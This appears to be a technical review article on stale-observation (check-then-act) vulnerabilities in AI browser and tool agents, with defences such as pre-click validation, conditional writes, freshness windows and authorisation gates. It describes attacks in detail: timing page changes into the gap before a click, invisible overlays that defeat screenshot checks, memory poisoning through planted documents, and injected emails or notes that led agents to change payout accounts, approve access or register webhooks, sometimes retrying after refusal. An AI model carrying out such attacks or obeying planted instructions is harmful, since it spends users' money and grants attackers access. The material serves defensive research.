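When an assistant clicks to buy a $500 ticket, the click reaches the airline several seconds after the model read the price. Jiang and colleagues define exactly when this delay becomes a vulnerability. Let s_c be the state of the page at the time of check, when the agent observes it, and s_u its state at the time of use, when the agent's action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the concrete element or value that the action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

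s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Any change to a page makes the assistant's earlier reading out of date, but the change matters only if it affects the action the assistant is about to take. If an airline replaces an advertisement at the bottom of the page, clicking the purchase button still buys the same ticket at the same price. If the fare rises to $700, the button looks the same but the click now accepts the higher price. Much the same problem arises when the user withdraws a permission between the reading and the click, or when the assistant uses a saved fare a week later.

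### A race from file systems

Programmers have known about this kind of flaw for decades. Suppose a program with high privileges writes to files on behalf of ordinary users. It checks that the user may write to a file and then opens the file, using the same path both times. Because a path is only a name, a malicious user can replace the file between the two steps with a symbolic link, a pointer to another file. The program might then overwrite the system's password file after checking only a harmless one.

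Operating systems provide two main remedies. A program can open the file first and make every later check and change through the open file, which stays the same even if someone changes what the path points to. It can also use a single operation that checks and acts together, so nothing can happen in between. An assistant gets part of the first remedy when it clicks on an element reference instead of at screen coordinates. Browsers don't offer outside programs a general version of the second.

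### Layout, data and expiry

Jiang and colleagues sort the changes that matter into three kinds: layout, data and expiry. To test agents against them, they built a benchmark called DynWeb, which has nine synthetic pages and five real websites. The synthetic pages change on a fixed schedule, and each has a rule for deciding whether the agent acted correctly.

| Kind of change | Synthetic pages | Real sites |
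|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves on to another advertisement; a late advertisement pushes an item down the page | Carousels on eBay and Amazon |
| Data | A ticket price rises; a rising share price falls; an item sells out; an auction passes the bidding limit | A share price on Yahoo Finance; the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap; a shared spreadsheet in Google Sheets |
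| Expiry | A one-time password expires; a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, times out | None |

The ticket's price rises from $500 to $700, above the $600 limit. The agent's click opens a purchase page that doesn't show the latest price, so the agent can't notice the increase later.

Expiry causes a different kind of damage. If the agent takes longer to plan than a one-time password lasts, the site rejects the password and issues another, and this can repeat until the site locks the user out. The formal condition doesn't fit this case well, because the agent types the same digits into the same box and only their validity has changed. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers it more directly by defining an action as stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is no longer valid on the screen the action reaches.

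### How ten agents performed

Seven of the ten open-source agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, resisted all five layout changes but failed all nine data and expiry cases.

The difference comes more from how the agents act on a page than from how they read it. Layout changes misdirected the agents that click at screen coordinates but not those that act on page elements. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed every case. Acting on elements can't help with the ticket, where the agent clicks the right button but the price is wrong, or with an expired password, which is invalid however the agent enters it.

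These results show what happens when a page changes during the gap, but not how often that happens. Some of the marking was also strict. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had since been updated, a test many human readers would also fail.

Su and colleagues estimate that an ordinary agent running the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash acted on a stale screen in 17.4% of its steps across 100 desktop tasks, even though the screens in that benchmark are largely static. They inferred staleness from changes on the screen, so the figure may include some harmless changes.

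### Checking the page just before the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, puts a check in ordinary code between the model's decision and the page:

1. When the agent observes the page, the system attaches two monitors that are built into browsers. One records added or removed elements, changed text, and changes to attributes that affect interaction, such as a link's address. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
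2. The monitors keep recording while the model plans.
3. Immediately before the action, the code looks at what they have recorded.
4. If they have recorded nothing, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system cancels it and alerts the user.

The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample application for computer use, one of the seven agents that had failed every test. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The share of cases that failed, which they call the trigger ratio, fell from 100% to 0%. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each pass through the agent's loop.

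A warning in the system prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The warned model still chose its action from an old observation, and nothing checked the page again before the click.

The 0% figure measures whether wrong actions were prevented, not whether tasks were completed. Cancelling the purchase is right when the ticket costs $700, but cancelling a sign-in because the one-time password has expired still leaves the user signed out. The monitors also detect only changes to the page. If the airline raises the fare on its server but leaves the old price on display, they record nothing and the purchase goes ahead.

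Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, has a narrower check for the browser's own agent. It stores the page content the agent last observed and compares it with the live page just before an action. For a click at coordinates, it checks that the element now at that spot is the one the agent observed there. For a click on an element, it checks that nothing covers the point where the click will land. A failed check stops the action only if a feature flag is on. Otherwise, the browser records the problem and clicks anyway.

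This check would catch DynWeb's subscription pop-up but not the $700 fare, because it doesn't compare text. But it should raise fewer false alarms than a monitor that reacts to changes anywhere on the page.

### Whether attackers can use the remaining gap

Validation and the click are still separate steps. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between them, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. They call this gap impractical to exploit because planning time varies and the attacker can't see when planning ends.

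That claim can be checked against their own stress test. Suppose planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. If an attacker schedules one page change, the chance that it falls within the gap is at most w/(b − a). With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6%.

The attacks succeeded less often in practice. A change scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded twice in 1,000 trials, and a change at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded three times in 1,000. Planning times probably varied more than in the simple model. With so few successes, the true rates could still be as high as about 0.7% and 0.9%.

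The risk to any one user is therefore low, but it is too strong to call the attack "impractical". At a success rate of 0.3%, a page with 100,000 visits from assistants would cause about 300 wrong actions, although most of the failed attempts would trigger alerts and might expose the attacker.

The formula also implies that the attack gets easier as planning times become more regular. If they varied by only one second, the best chance would rise to 13%. Attackers can measure planning times in advance. In *Mind the Gap* (not the 2025 paper of the same name), a study of Android agents, Qian and colleagues assume an attacker who has timed the agent on a similar phone. Their malicious app shows a harmless screen, then brings another app to the front while the agent is thinking, so that a tap meant for "new note" lands on "purchase". The six agents they tested left gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds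 between reading the screen and acting, and redirecting a single action always worked. But the attackers had seconds to make the switch, so the study doesn't show that anyone could time a change to a tenth of a second.

An attacker who can run scripts on the page may not have to guess when the click will happen. Scripts can detect when the pointer moves over a button and when the button is pressed. These events can occur after validation but before the click is complete, so a script could respond by changing a hidden amount in a form. The stress test covered only attackers who guess the timing.

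Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, found a similar contrast in a database. One of their agents read a record, checked it and then wrote to it in a separate step. When up to sixteen other programs changed records at random moments, at most 0.2% of its attempts were unsafe, compared with as many as 66% for an agent that didn't check. But when the researchers forced each change into the gap between check and write, every harmful change got through, just as with no check. Checking a page just before clicking similarly protects well against chance changes, such as an ordinary fare increase, but much less well against someone who can choose when the page changes.

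### False alarms on busy pages

A validator that cancels whenever anything relevant to interaction changes will also cancel good actions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and live widgets can set off their monitors, but did not measure how often this happens. On an airline page with a countdown or a rotating advertisement, their check might interrupt every booking, and a user who keeps seeing alerts will probably start to ignore them.

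Tests of a different validator show how much this depends on the page. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) describes a validator that takes a new screenshot just before each click. It compares both the area around the target and the rest of the screen with the earlier screenshot, and checks for suspicious new windows. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker.

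Su and colleagues then tried the same check on 49 web tasks that included live dashboards, carousels and games. Task success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with a large model, and from 34.7% to 32.0% with a smaller one. The second drop is well within the variation between runs. Most of the losses came on dashboards and brief notifications, because a pixel comparison can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

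Screenshots also miss invisible changes. Xu's validator stopped all 180 attacks in which a new window appeared over the screen or the click target. When the attacker put a transparent layer over the page to catch the click, the validator stopped only one attack in 45, and that was by chance. Xu assumes an attacker who can already run programs on the user's computer, a much stronger position than that of someone posting a review.

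One way to reduce false alarms is to judge what a change means. Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, uses a small model to watch the screen and answer fixed questions, such as whether the agent's target is still there. Ordinary code compares the answers with thresholds to determine whether to cancel the click. In one colour-matching game, an agent chose a cyan square, but the squares changed places during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent chose correctly on its next attempt.

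With the large model, NightWatch raised the success rate on the 49 web tasks to 44.2%. When it could not cancel clicks, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. NightWatch is a good way to make an assistant more reliable, but it relies only on pixels, so Xu's transparent layer would probably get past it too.

### Gaps between tool calls

An assistant that uses tools instead of clicking has the same problem between calls. It may find Tuesday afternoon free in a calendar, but a colleague could take the slot before the assistant books a meeting. For the 2025 paper *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench from the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that needed at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that in 56 of the 66, a later call relied on data that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. The count doesn't measure how often an attack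 would succeed, only how common the exposure is.

They tested three defences with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Defence | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and code stops the agent when it is about to complete such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans |
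| Tool fusing | Two risky calls become a single tool | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Together, the defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. Those percentages probably count only the sequences that the monitor flagged, because the researchers had found by hand that most plans were vulnerable. The monitor did poorly because it had only the tool descriptions, and whether reading a calendar and then sending an email is risky depends on what the user asked for.

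Tool fusing worked best because it removes the model's thinking time from the gap. For the flight, a fused tool would read the fare, compare it with $600 and pay in one call. If the tool still sends the airline one request for the fare and another for the payment, the fare can change between them.

### Making the check part of the action

The gap closes completely only if the check happens in the sink, the component that makes an action's effect lasting, such as the airline's booking database. The web already supports this with conditional requests. When the server sends the fare, it attaches a tag that identifies the fare's current version. The assistant's code returns the tag with the booking in a header called If-Match, and the server makes the booking only if the version is still the same. The server has to compare the versions and make the booking as one operation, or the fare could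 change between the two steps.

A version number changes for trivial reasons as well as important ones. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for approval. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit drops to £90, but not if the limit drops to £50 or another worker issues the refund first. A version check would block the refund after any of these changes. The paper's system, ATR, records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change could affect. It gave the right answer in 210,000 runs, but the runs repeated only 15 cases, and the researchers marked the answers with the same rules they had given the system.

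Zheng and colleagues compared such checks on a real database, using 16 operations, including deleting a file and granting a role. They paired changes that made an action unsafe with changes that didn't.

| Check made as part of the write | Harmful changes that got through | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | None |
| Nothing in the system has changed | None | 100% |
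| This record's version has not changed | None | 80% |
| The stated conditions still hold | None | None |

The 80% reflects the design of the test, in which four out of five harmless changes touched the record. For the flight, the stated conditions might be that the total is at most $600 and the seat is still available. The airline could then edit the baggage rules without blocking the booking.

Stated conditions work only if someone thinks of them all. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't mention. The conditions missed all five, while the version check caught three. A developer who can't list every fact that matters is therefore safer with a version check, despite the extra refusals.

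Conditions that depend on other records need more care. In one test, an agent deleted a file while another program was adding a reference to it in a different table. When the two operations overlapped, all 100 deletions were unsafe, even with "no references exist" added to the delete command. The researchers fixed this by making both programs take the same lock first, but no such lock spans two companies' servers. Lyu and colleagues likewise warn that a conditional write protects only the facts that the target checks, so an airline can't guarantee that a hotel room on another site is still free.

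Code outside the model should store the version number, because the model may write a different number from the one it saw. If the wrong number happens to match the new version, the database accepts the write. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software kept its own record. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals.

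The wording of a refusal also matters because the agent may try again. Small open models retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time when the refusal mentioned only a version change and came with a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried it 1.6% of the time when the refusal named the failed condition and gave the current value. An airline's error message should therefore state that the fare is now $700 and the limit is $600.

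Jiang and colleagues propose two additions to browsers for cases where an assistant has to click. One would briefly freeze the part of the page around the target. The other would let the agent submit an action with a precondition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the precondition still held. Chromium's check already does something similar for Chrome's own agent, but the agent can't specify the precondition. If the precondition could include the displayed price, the browser would not click at $700.

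Even then, the browser could check only the price on the page, and the airline charges the price on its server. If the airline won't accept a booking with a maximum price, the user can still set a limit through the bank. A payment card capped at $600 would decline a $700 charge, even if the fare changed at the last moment.

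## Memory, chat history and saved results

A saved copy of a page can be weeks old when the assistant uses it. Suppose the user looks at Lisbon flights on Monday, then asks the assistant on Friday to book "the one we talked about". The assistant may work from what it saved on Monday, when the fare was $500, without checking the current fare.

### How an observation outlives its page

An observation can remain in four places. During a conversation, the chat context keeps everything the model has read, sometimes across browser tabs. Long-term memory holds facts that the assistant, or a separate program monitoring the conversation, has saved for later sessions. When a conversation exceeds the model's input limit, the application may replace the older part with a summary. The application may also cache a tool result and return the saved copy when the model repeats the call.

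Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that browsers differ in what they carry over between tabs and chats. Chrome with Gemini and Edge with Copilot shared the current chat between tabs, and Claude for Chrome did so with permission. ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats. When the researchers asked Comet late in their tests which animals Alice likes, it listed seven that it had collected from past conversations and pages.

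A malicious page could have added an eighth just by stating it, without any prompt injection. The researchers give a more worrying example, which they did not test, of a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and lists a false phone number. The assistant might recognise the site as fake while the page is open, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may find the false one in its history and no longer connect it with that site.

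### What a summary leaves out

On Monday the assistant read a $500 fare from the airline and a customer's claim that the ticket includes a checked bag. A summary might say, "The Lisbon flight costs $500 and includes a checked bag." This sentence doesn't show that the information about the bag came from a stranger or that the fare dates from Monday.

*Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), treats a stored item's timestamp and the transformation that produced it as part of its provenance. It warns that condensing memories can delete the identifier or date that a later action needs, even though the summary still scores well on tests of general recall. An old memory can then override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired.

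Rewriting also helps an attacker get past filters that look for particular wording. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an attack can work without the stored memory copying the planted text, as long as the meaning survives. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents retrieve stored memories without checking where they came from, and it measured an average success rate of 50.46% for six classes of memory attack.

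Summaries can also make old facts look new. If the software labels each entry with the date it was written, a summary written on Friday gives Monday's fare a Friday date. A summary should instead inherit the labels of everything in it, including every possible writer, as in information-flow control. It should also take the earliest expiry time of any fact it contains.

### Planted memories

Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store something false or harmful that affects its later behaviour. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) traces the idea from AgentPoison, which showed that a poisoned memory can hijack an agent's actions, to Zombie Agents, in which malicious web pages planted the memories.

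Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested an attacker who controls one document and has no access to the memory store or to later conversations. The attack has to pass three stages:

1. **Saving.** GPT-5.5 saved planted memories about the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour in 99.8% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For memories meant to trigger actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%.
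2. **Retrieval.** A separate model chose which memories to load. It picked the planted one 90% to 98% of the time when the later request was on a related topic, but only 3% to 18% of the time otherwise.
3. **Use.** Once loaded for a related task, the memory changed the agent's actions in 60% to 89% of trials, depending on the model.

With all three stages combined, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks. In a further test of some successful attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, each product saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the test used only attacks that had already worked.

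In the flight example, an attacker might plant a memory that the user always adds travel insurance. It would probably have no effect until the user booked a trip, and then look like a helpful preference.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single passage in one tool result during an agent's first session and followed it through a series of later, ordinary tasks. Using an agent that ran GPT-5.6 Luna, they compared five open-source memory systems, first with a simple attack and then with one that another model had refined for each system. The table gives the results as percentages.

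| Memory system | What it stores | Simple attack saved | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected, simple attack | Later tasks affected, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | Memory in several tiers | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
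| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Whether a memory system returns planted text depends heavily on its design. Mem0 extracts facts from each session, which probably removed some of the planted text. Graphiti usually saved the text but often didn't return it. In one inspected run, it had stored the passage word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left the passage out.

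These agents started with empty memories. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks came from several domains, the refined attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. An assistant that someone has used for months is closer to this second case. Even so, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with Memora.

Deleting the original entry may not remove the attack, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, which then serves as a precedent. With the refined attacks, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved at least some of it from these later entries. To remove the later entries too, a developer needs a record of which memories came from which.

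Warnings in the system prompt gave uneven protection. One carefully tuned warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved planted preferences from 95.0% to 6.2%, but Pulipaka and colleagues raised the rate to 64.6% by adapting the attack to the warning. A stricter option is to let code save only what the user typed and confirmed, but the assistant would lose some useful details it had read, such as a booking reference.

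### True memories that have expired

A memory can also cause harm without an attacker if the world has changed since it was saved. Using an old memory isn't always an error, though. The scoring rules of *PACMI* (2026), a system for invalidating outdated memories, allow an agent to use an old memory to answer a question about the past but not to present it as current.

Even when retrieval finds the newest fact, a model may answer with an outdated one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. With the newest fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every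 new error, the model gave the outdated answer.

The outdated answers often matched common knowledge, while the updates were invented. One update named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may therefore have preferred the familiar answer, whatever its age. In a related test with Qwen2.5, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the text always included the newest fact.

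Tool-using agents show a similar weakness. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent's retrieved memories contained the correct latest value in 55 difficult episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

People often don't announce that a fact has changed. A user who lives in Seattle may later mention setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 such scenarios and tests each with a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a question that assumes it does, and a request that depends on the change without mentioning it.

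The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When the old and new statements concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but flagged the outdated fact only 30% of the time if the question assumed it was still true. A request to "book my usual flight from Seattle" contains the same kind of assumption if the user has since moved. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that passes a direct test could still book from the wrong city.

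Existing memory systems often kept both the old and new versions of a fact without deciding between them. When new information arrived, LightMem, the best of the five tested, found the related old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. CUPMEM, a prototype built for the same study, makes this decision when it saves new information, marking related older entries as current, stale, replaced or unresolved. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But a language model still makes the decision, and the prototype scored only 32% to 43% on requests that didn't mention the change.

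### Checking source and age together

Defending only against planted memories, or only against outdated ones, can make the other problem worse. If the assistant always trusts the newest memory, an attacker can replace a true fact by planting a later false one. If it trusts anything the airline wrote, it will still accept Monday's fare on Friday. An attacker can also combine the two problems by resubmitting a genuine but outdated record.

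*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests both checks on computer networks. In its system, EvidenceNet, AI agents change router settings, and trusted software then collects readings to find out whether the change worked. The software records which router each reading came from, when it was taken, and a fingerprint of the output. It also keeps a counter that goes up with every configuration change.

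The researchers prepared 27 sets of readings that looked satisfactory but were unacceptable. Nine came from the wrong router, nine contained a substituted record, and nine predated a fault. A judge that saw only the content accepted all 27. A deterministic check of source and age rejected all 27 and accepted all nine valid sets.

The judge had little chance of doing better, because the content was fine and the judge had no information about its source or age. In the nine stale cases, it therefore declared a broken network healthy. In a second test, the defects were visible in the text. They included an outdated snapshot and a reading that a later one contradicted. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, still accepted all 24 altered sets. A rule-based checker rejected them all, but the researchers had written its rules for exactly those defects.

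### The freshness window

The simplest check on age is a freshness window. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, defines one for agents that exchange evidence. At time t, code accepts an item issued at time r only if

0 ≤ t − r ≤ Δ

where Δ is the longest acceptable age. If the airline issues a fare at 14:00 and Δ is five minutes, the code accepts it until 14:05. The left-hand inequality rejects items dated in the future, which would otherwise last longer than they should.

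The test is only as reliable as r. A hostile page can display a false update time, and a model can miscopy a date, so the timestamp must come from a source that neither can influence. Ideally, the airline would sign the fare and its issue time together. Otherwise, the assistant's own code can record when the response arrived, though a cached page may already have been an hour old by then.

A time window also doesn't stop anyone from reusing an item before it expires. Someone could apply a discount code meant for one booking to three bookings within five minutes. Alqithami suggests keeping a record of used items, or designing the operation so that repeating it has no further effect. A separate check must confirm that the item belongs to the current task, because a fare to Porto shouldn't be used to book a trip to Lisbon, however recent it is.

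### Keeping grounds and age apart

If a system combines source and age into one confidence score, a week-old fare from a reliable source might score the same as a minute-old rumour. The score would not show whether to reread the source or find a better one.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that gives each fact two labels. One grades the grounds for the fact as proven, partial or unknown, and the other marks it as fresh or stale. A conclusion takes the weakest grade among the facts it rests on. If any of those facts is stale, the system refuses to answer, however strong the grounds, and lists what needs rechecking. If a fact has changed but its new value is unavailable, the system marks the conclusion "unprovable". If an airline's page failed to load, an assistant built this way would tell the user that it couldn't confirm the fare.

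EA-Graph detects staleness by comparing fingerprints of the content instead of using a clock. Its evaluation used seven generated codebases, each with 96 behaviours that an earlier session had verified. After an update, the agent had to identify which verifications no longer held. The score was F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median score of 1.000 with EA-Graph, 0.270 with ordinary written notes and 0.286 with no notes. Claude Sonnet 5 did nearly as well without EA-Graph as with it, so a stronger model may gain little. The tests didn't cover the partial and unknown grades.

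In one session, EA-Graph gave Haiku the correct list of stale items, but Haiku's reasoning led it to reject most of them, and it scored 0.364. Code that the model can't override should therefore refuse any payment that relies on stale data.

### Choosing Δ and paying for another look

How long an assistant should reuse a saved result depends on how fast the data changes and how much harm an error would do. If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that a value has changed by age Δ is 1 − e^(−λΔ). To keep that chance below a small number ε, Δ should be at most about ε/λ. If a fare changes every six hours on average and the user accepts a 1% risk that it is out of date, the assistant can reuse it for about 3.6 minutes. At the same risk, it can reuse baggage rules that change once a year on average for nearly four days.

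Real changes are less regular than the formula assumes. Fares may change several times on a busy afternoon, and a dishonest seller can choose when to change a price. The formula is therefore only a starting point, and some data needs a different rule.

| Saved data | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| Fare and seat availability | A few minutes for comparing flights; check again as part of the payment |
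| Baggage rules | A few days |
| Passport number | Until the passport's expiry date, or until the user reports a new one |
| Preference for an aisle seat | Until the user changes it |
| Claim from a customer review | No window makes it reliable enough to determine a payment |

Reading again costs time and money. It also exposes the model to hostile text again, unless ordinary code fetches only the airline's price field.

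The amount of rereading also depends on how much expires at once. EvidenceNet discards every earlier reading after any successful configuration change, which is safe but means collecting them all again. In EA-Graph's test codebases, expiring whole files would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours when only about 17 were affected. For the flight, a new fare shouldn't make the assistant ask for the passport number again. The assistant can also put off rereading a value until an action depends on it. It can use Monday's fare to remind the user which flight they discussed, as long as it gives the fare's date and gets a new fare before paying.

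## Whose authority an action uses

An assistant needs permission to make a purchase, even when the fare it uses came directly from the airline seconds ago. Otherwise, it may buy something nobody asked for. Developers often mistake a valid login or an available tool for permission.

Suppose a shop owner's assistant reads email and has a tool for changing the bank account that receives the shop's card payments. An attacker sends an email that causes the model to call that tool with the attacker's account number.

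| Check | What it establishes | Result for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Session authority | The request carries the owner's valid login or key | Passes |
| Access to the tool | The developer gave the model this tool, and the arguments have the right types | Passes |
| Per-call authorisation | The owner allows this account number in this call | Fails |

The attacker's account is real, so its number has the right length and type. A program that checks only the login and the tool list will make the change. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a program a confused deputy, because the model supplies both the action and the only evidence that anyone allowed it.

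Permission for one step also doesn't cover the next. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone.

### What three frameworks check by default

Most developers use a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools, rather than writing the assistant's loop themselves. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three such frameworks and found that none of them, by default, checks the values in a call before running it and refuses the call if the check fails.

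LangChain looks up the tool the model names and runs it with the model's arguments. Developers can attach callbacks that observe each call, but they can't rely on these callbacks to block it. LangGraph, its companion library, works in much the same way.

LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists. If the tool doesn't exist, the model receives an error message and the framework records no security event. A person can approve a call only if the tool's author built an approval step into it.

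The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe, so its operations can involve real money. A developer can choose which kinds of operation the toolkit offers and limit the permissions of the key it uses. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that requested changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change in a simulated payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

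The audit doesn't treat these defaults as vulnerabilities, since the frameworks leave authorisation to developers and let them add it. It covers particular versions of the code, and Stripe's hosted server may make checks that the toolkit lacks. But a developer who has restricted the tool list could easily believe that no further authorisation checks are needed.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, is a gate between the model and the tools. It applies five rules to each call:

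1. The tool must be in the policy. This refuses misspelt tool names and tools the model has discovered for itself.
2. Each restricted argument must have a value on that argument's list. The payout account, for example, must be one the operator has verified.
3. A payment must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires an idempotency key, trusted code must have supplied one. This is a unique reference that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and charge only once.
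5. The gate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the gate.

An earlier version of the amount rule refused any amount greater than the $600 ceiling, but it let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so the rule didn't refuse it. To fix this, the current rule accepts only finite numbers within the allowed range. A developer writing any gate can avoid this kind of error by defining the acceptable values and refusing the rest.

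A set of 48 unauthorised calls, which used tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters and unusual numeric types, exposed the bug. The corrected gate refused all 48. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack the gate for 40 rounds, telling it after each refusal which rule it had broken. GLM-5.2 produced 29 unauthorised calls, nine malformed calls and two harmless calls. The gate refused all 29 unauthorised calls and allowed the two harmless ones. In a separate test, it also allowed all ten legitimate calls.

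ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call, so these zeros aren't failure rates in the usual sense. Repeating the tests would add nothing, but an untried trick could still work, as NaN did. The more useful result comes from a simulated payment assistant, in which ScopeGate refused every unauthorised payout the model attempted. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, two of the cheap models that did worst in the 27-model sweep, each attempted such a payout in all ten trials.

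The gate works only if the model can't influence the policy. An injected email can change the account number in the model's call but not the operator's list of verified accounts. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out any policy entry that comes from a model's output, even one written before the conversation starts.

The published algorithm also has a gap that a developer could miss. It blocks tools that the policy doesn't list, but it checks only the arguments that the policy restricts. If the operator restricts the payout account but forgets to restrict the receipt address, the model can put any address there.

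A fixed policy is also too loose for most individual tasks. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an administrator who caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. If a user then asks the agent to pay $100, the cap would still allow it to pay $499. The gate therefore has to check each action against what the user asked for.

### Approving access that nobody requested

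Hossen tested a gate that has this information. The gate uses an authority envelope, which is the set of exact actions that a user's task authorises. The envelope is fixed before the assistant reads anything. The tests ran in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 operating a browser on a simulated service, which treated every request as coming from the signed-in user.

In the consent scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. In a note on that page, the attacker claims that the work can't proceed until someone clears an access review, and links to the service's own consent page. There, a third-party program called Billing Export Helper is requesting access to the account Billing Workspace, and clicking "Approve access" grants it. The user asked only for a summary, so the envelope is empty.

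The other scenario concerns a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends an account's events. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide, and the attacker's note in the guide supplies an address. Here the user did delegate setup work, which could include registering a webhook, but they never chose where to send the account's billing events, so this envelope is empty too.

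The gate is in the service. When an approval arrives, the gate compares the program and account with the envelope and checks that the submitted scope (the extent of the access) is the one the service displayed. For a webhook, it compares the whole address. The table shows how many runs completed the action.

| Condition | Consent grants | Webhook registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 53 of 53 | 20 of 20 |
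| Attack, with the gate | 0 of 53 | 0 of 17 |
| Task names the action, with the gate | 53 of 53 | 20 of 20 |
| Same task as the attack, harmless note | 0 of 72 | 0 of 20 |

Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. The scope requested on the consent page always contained the word "privileged". One version of the page also included an instruction to review the request before approving it, but this made no difference.

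The gate didn't make the agents less susceptible to attack. They sent the unauthorised request in all 70 gated attack runs, and often sent it again after a refusal. The service rejected all 103 requests.

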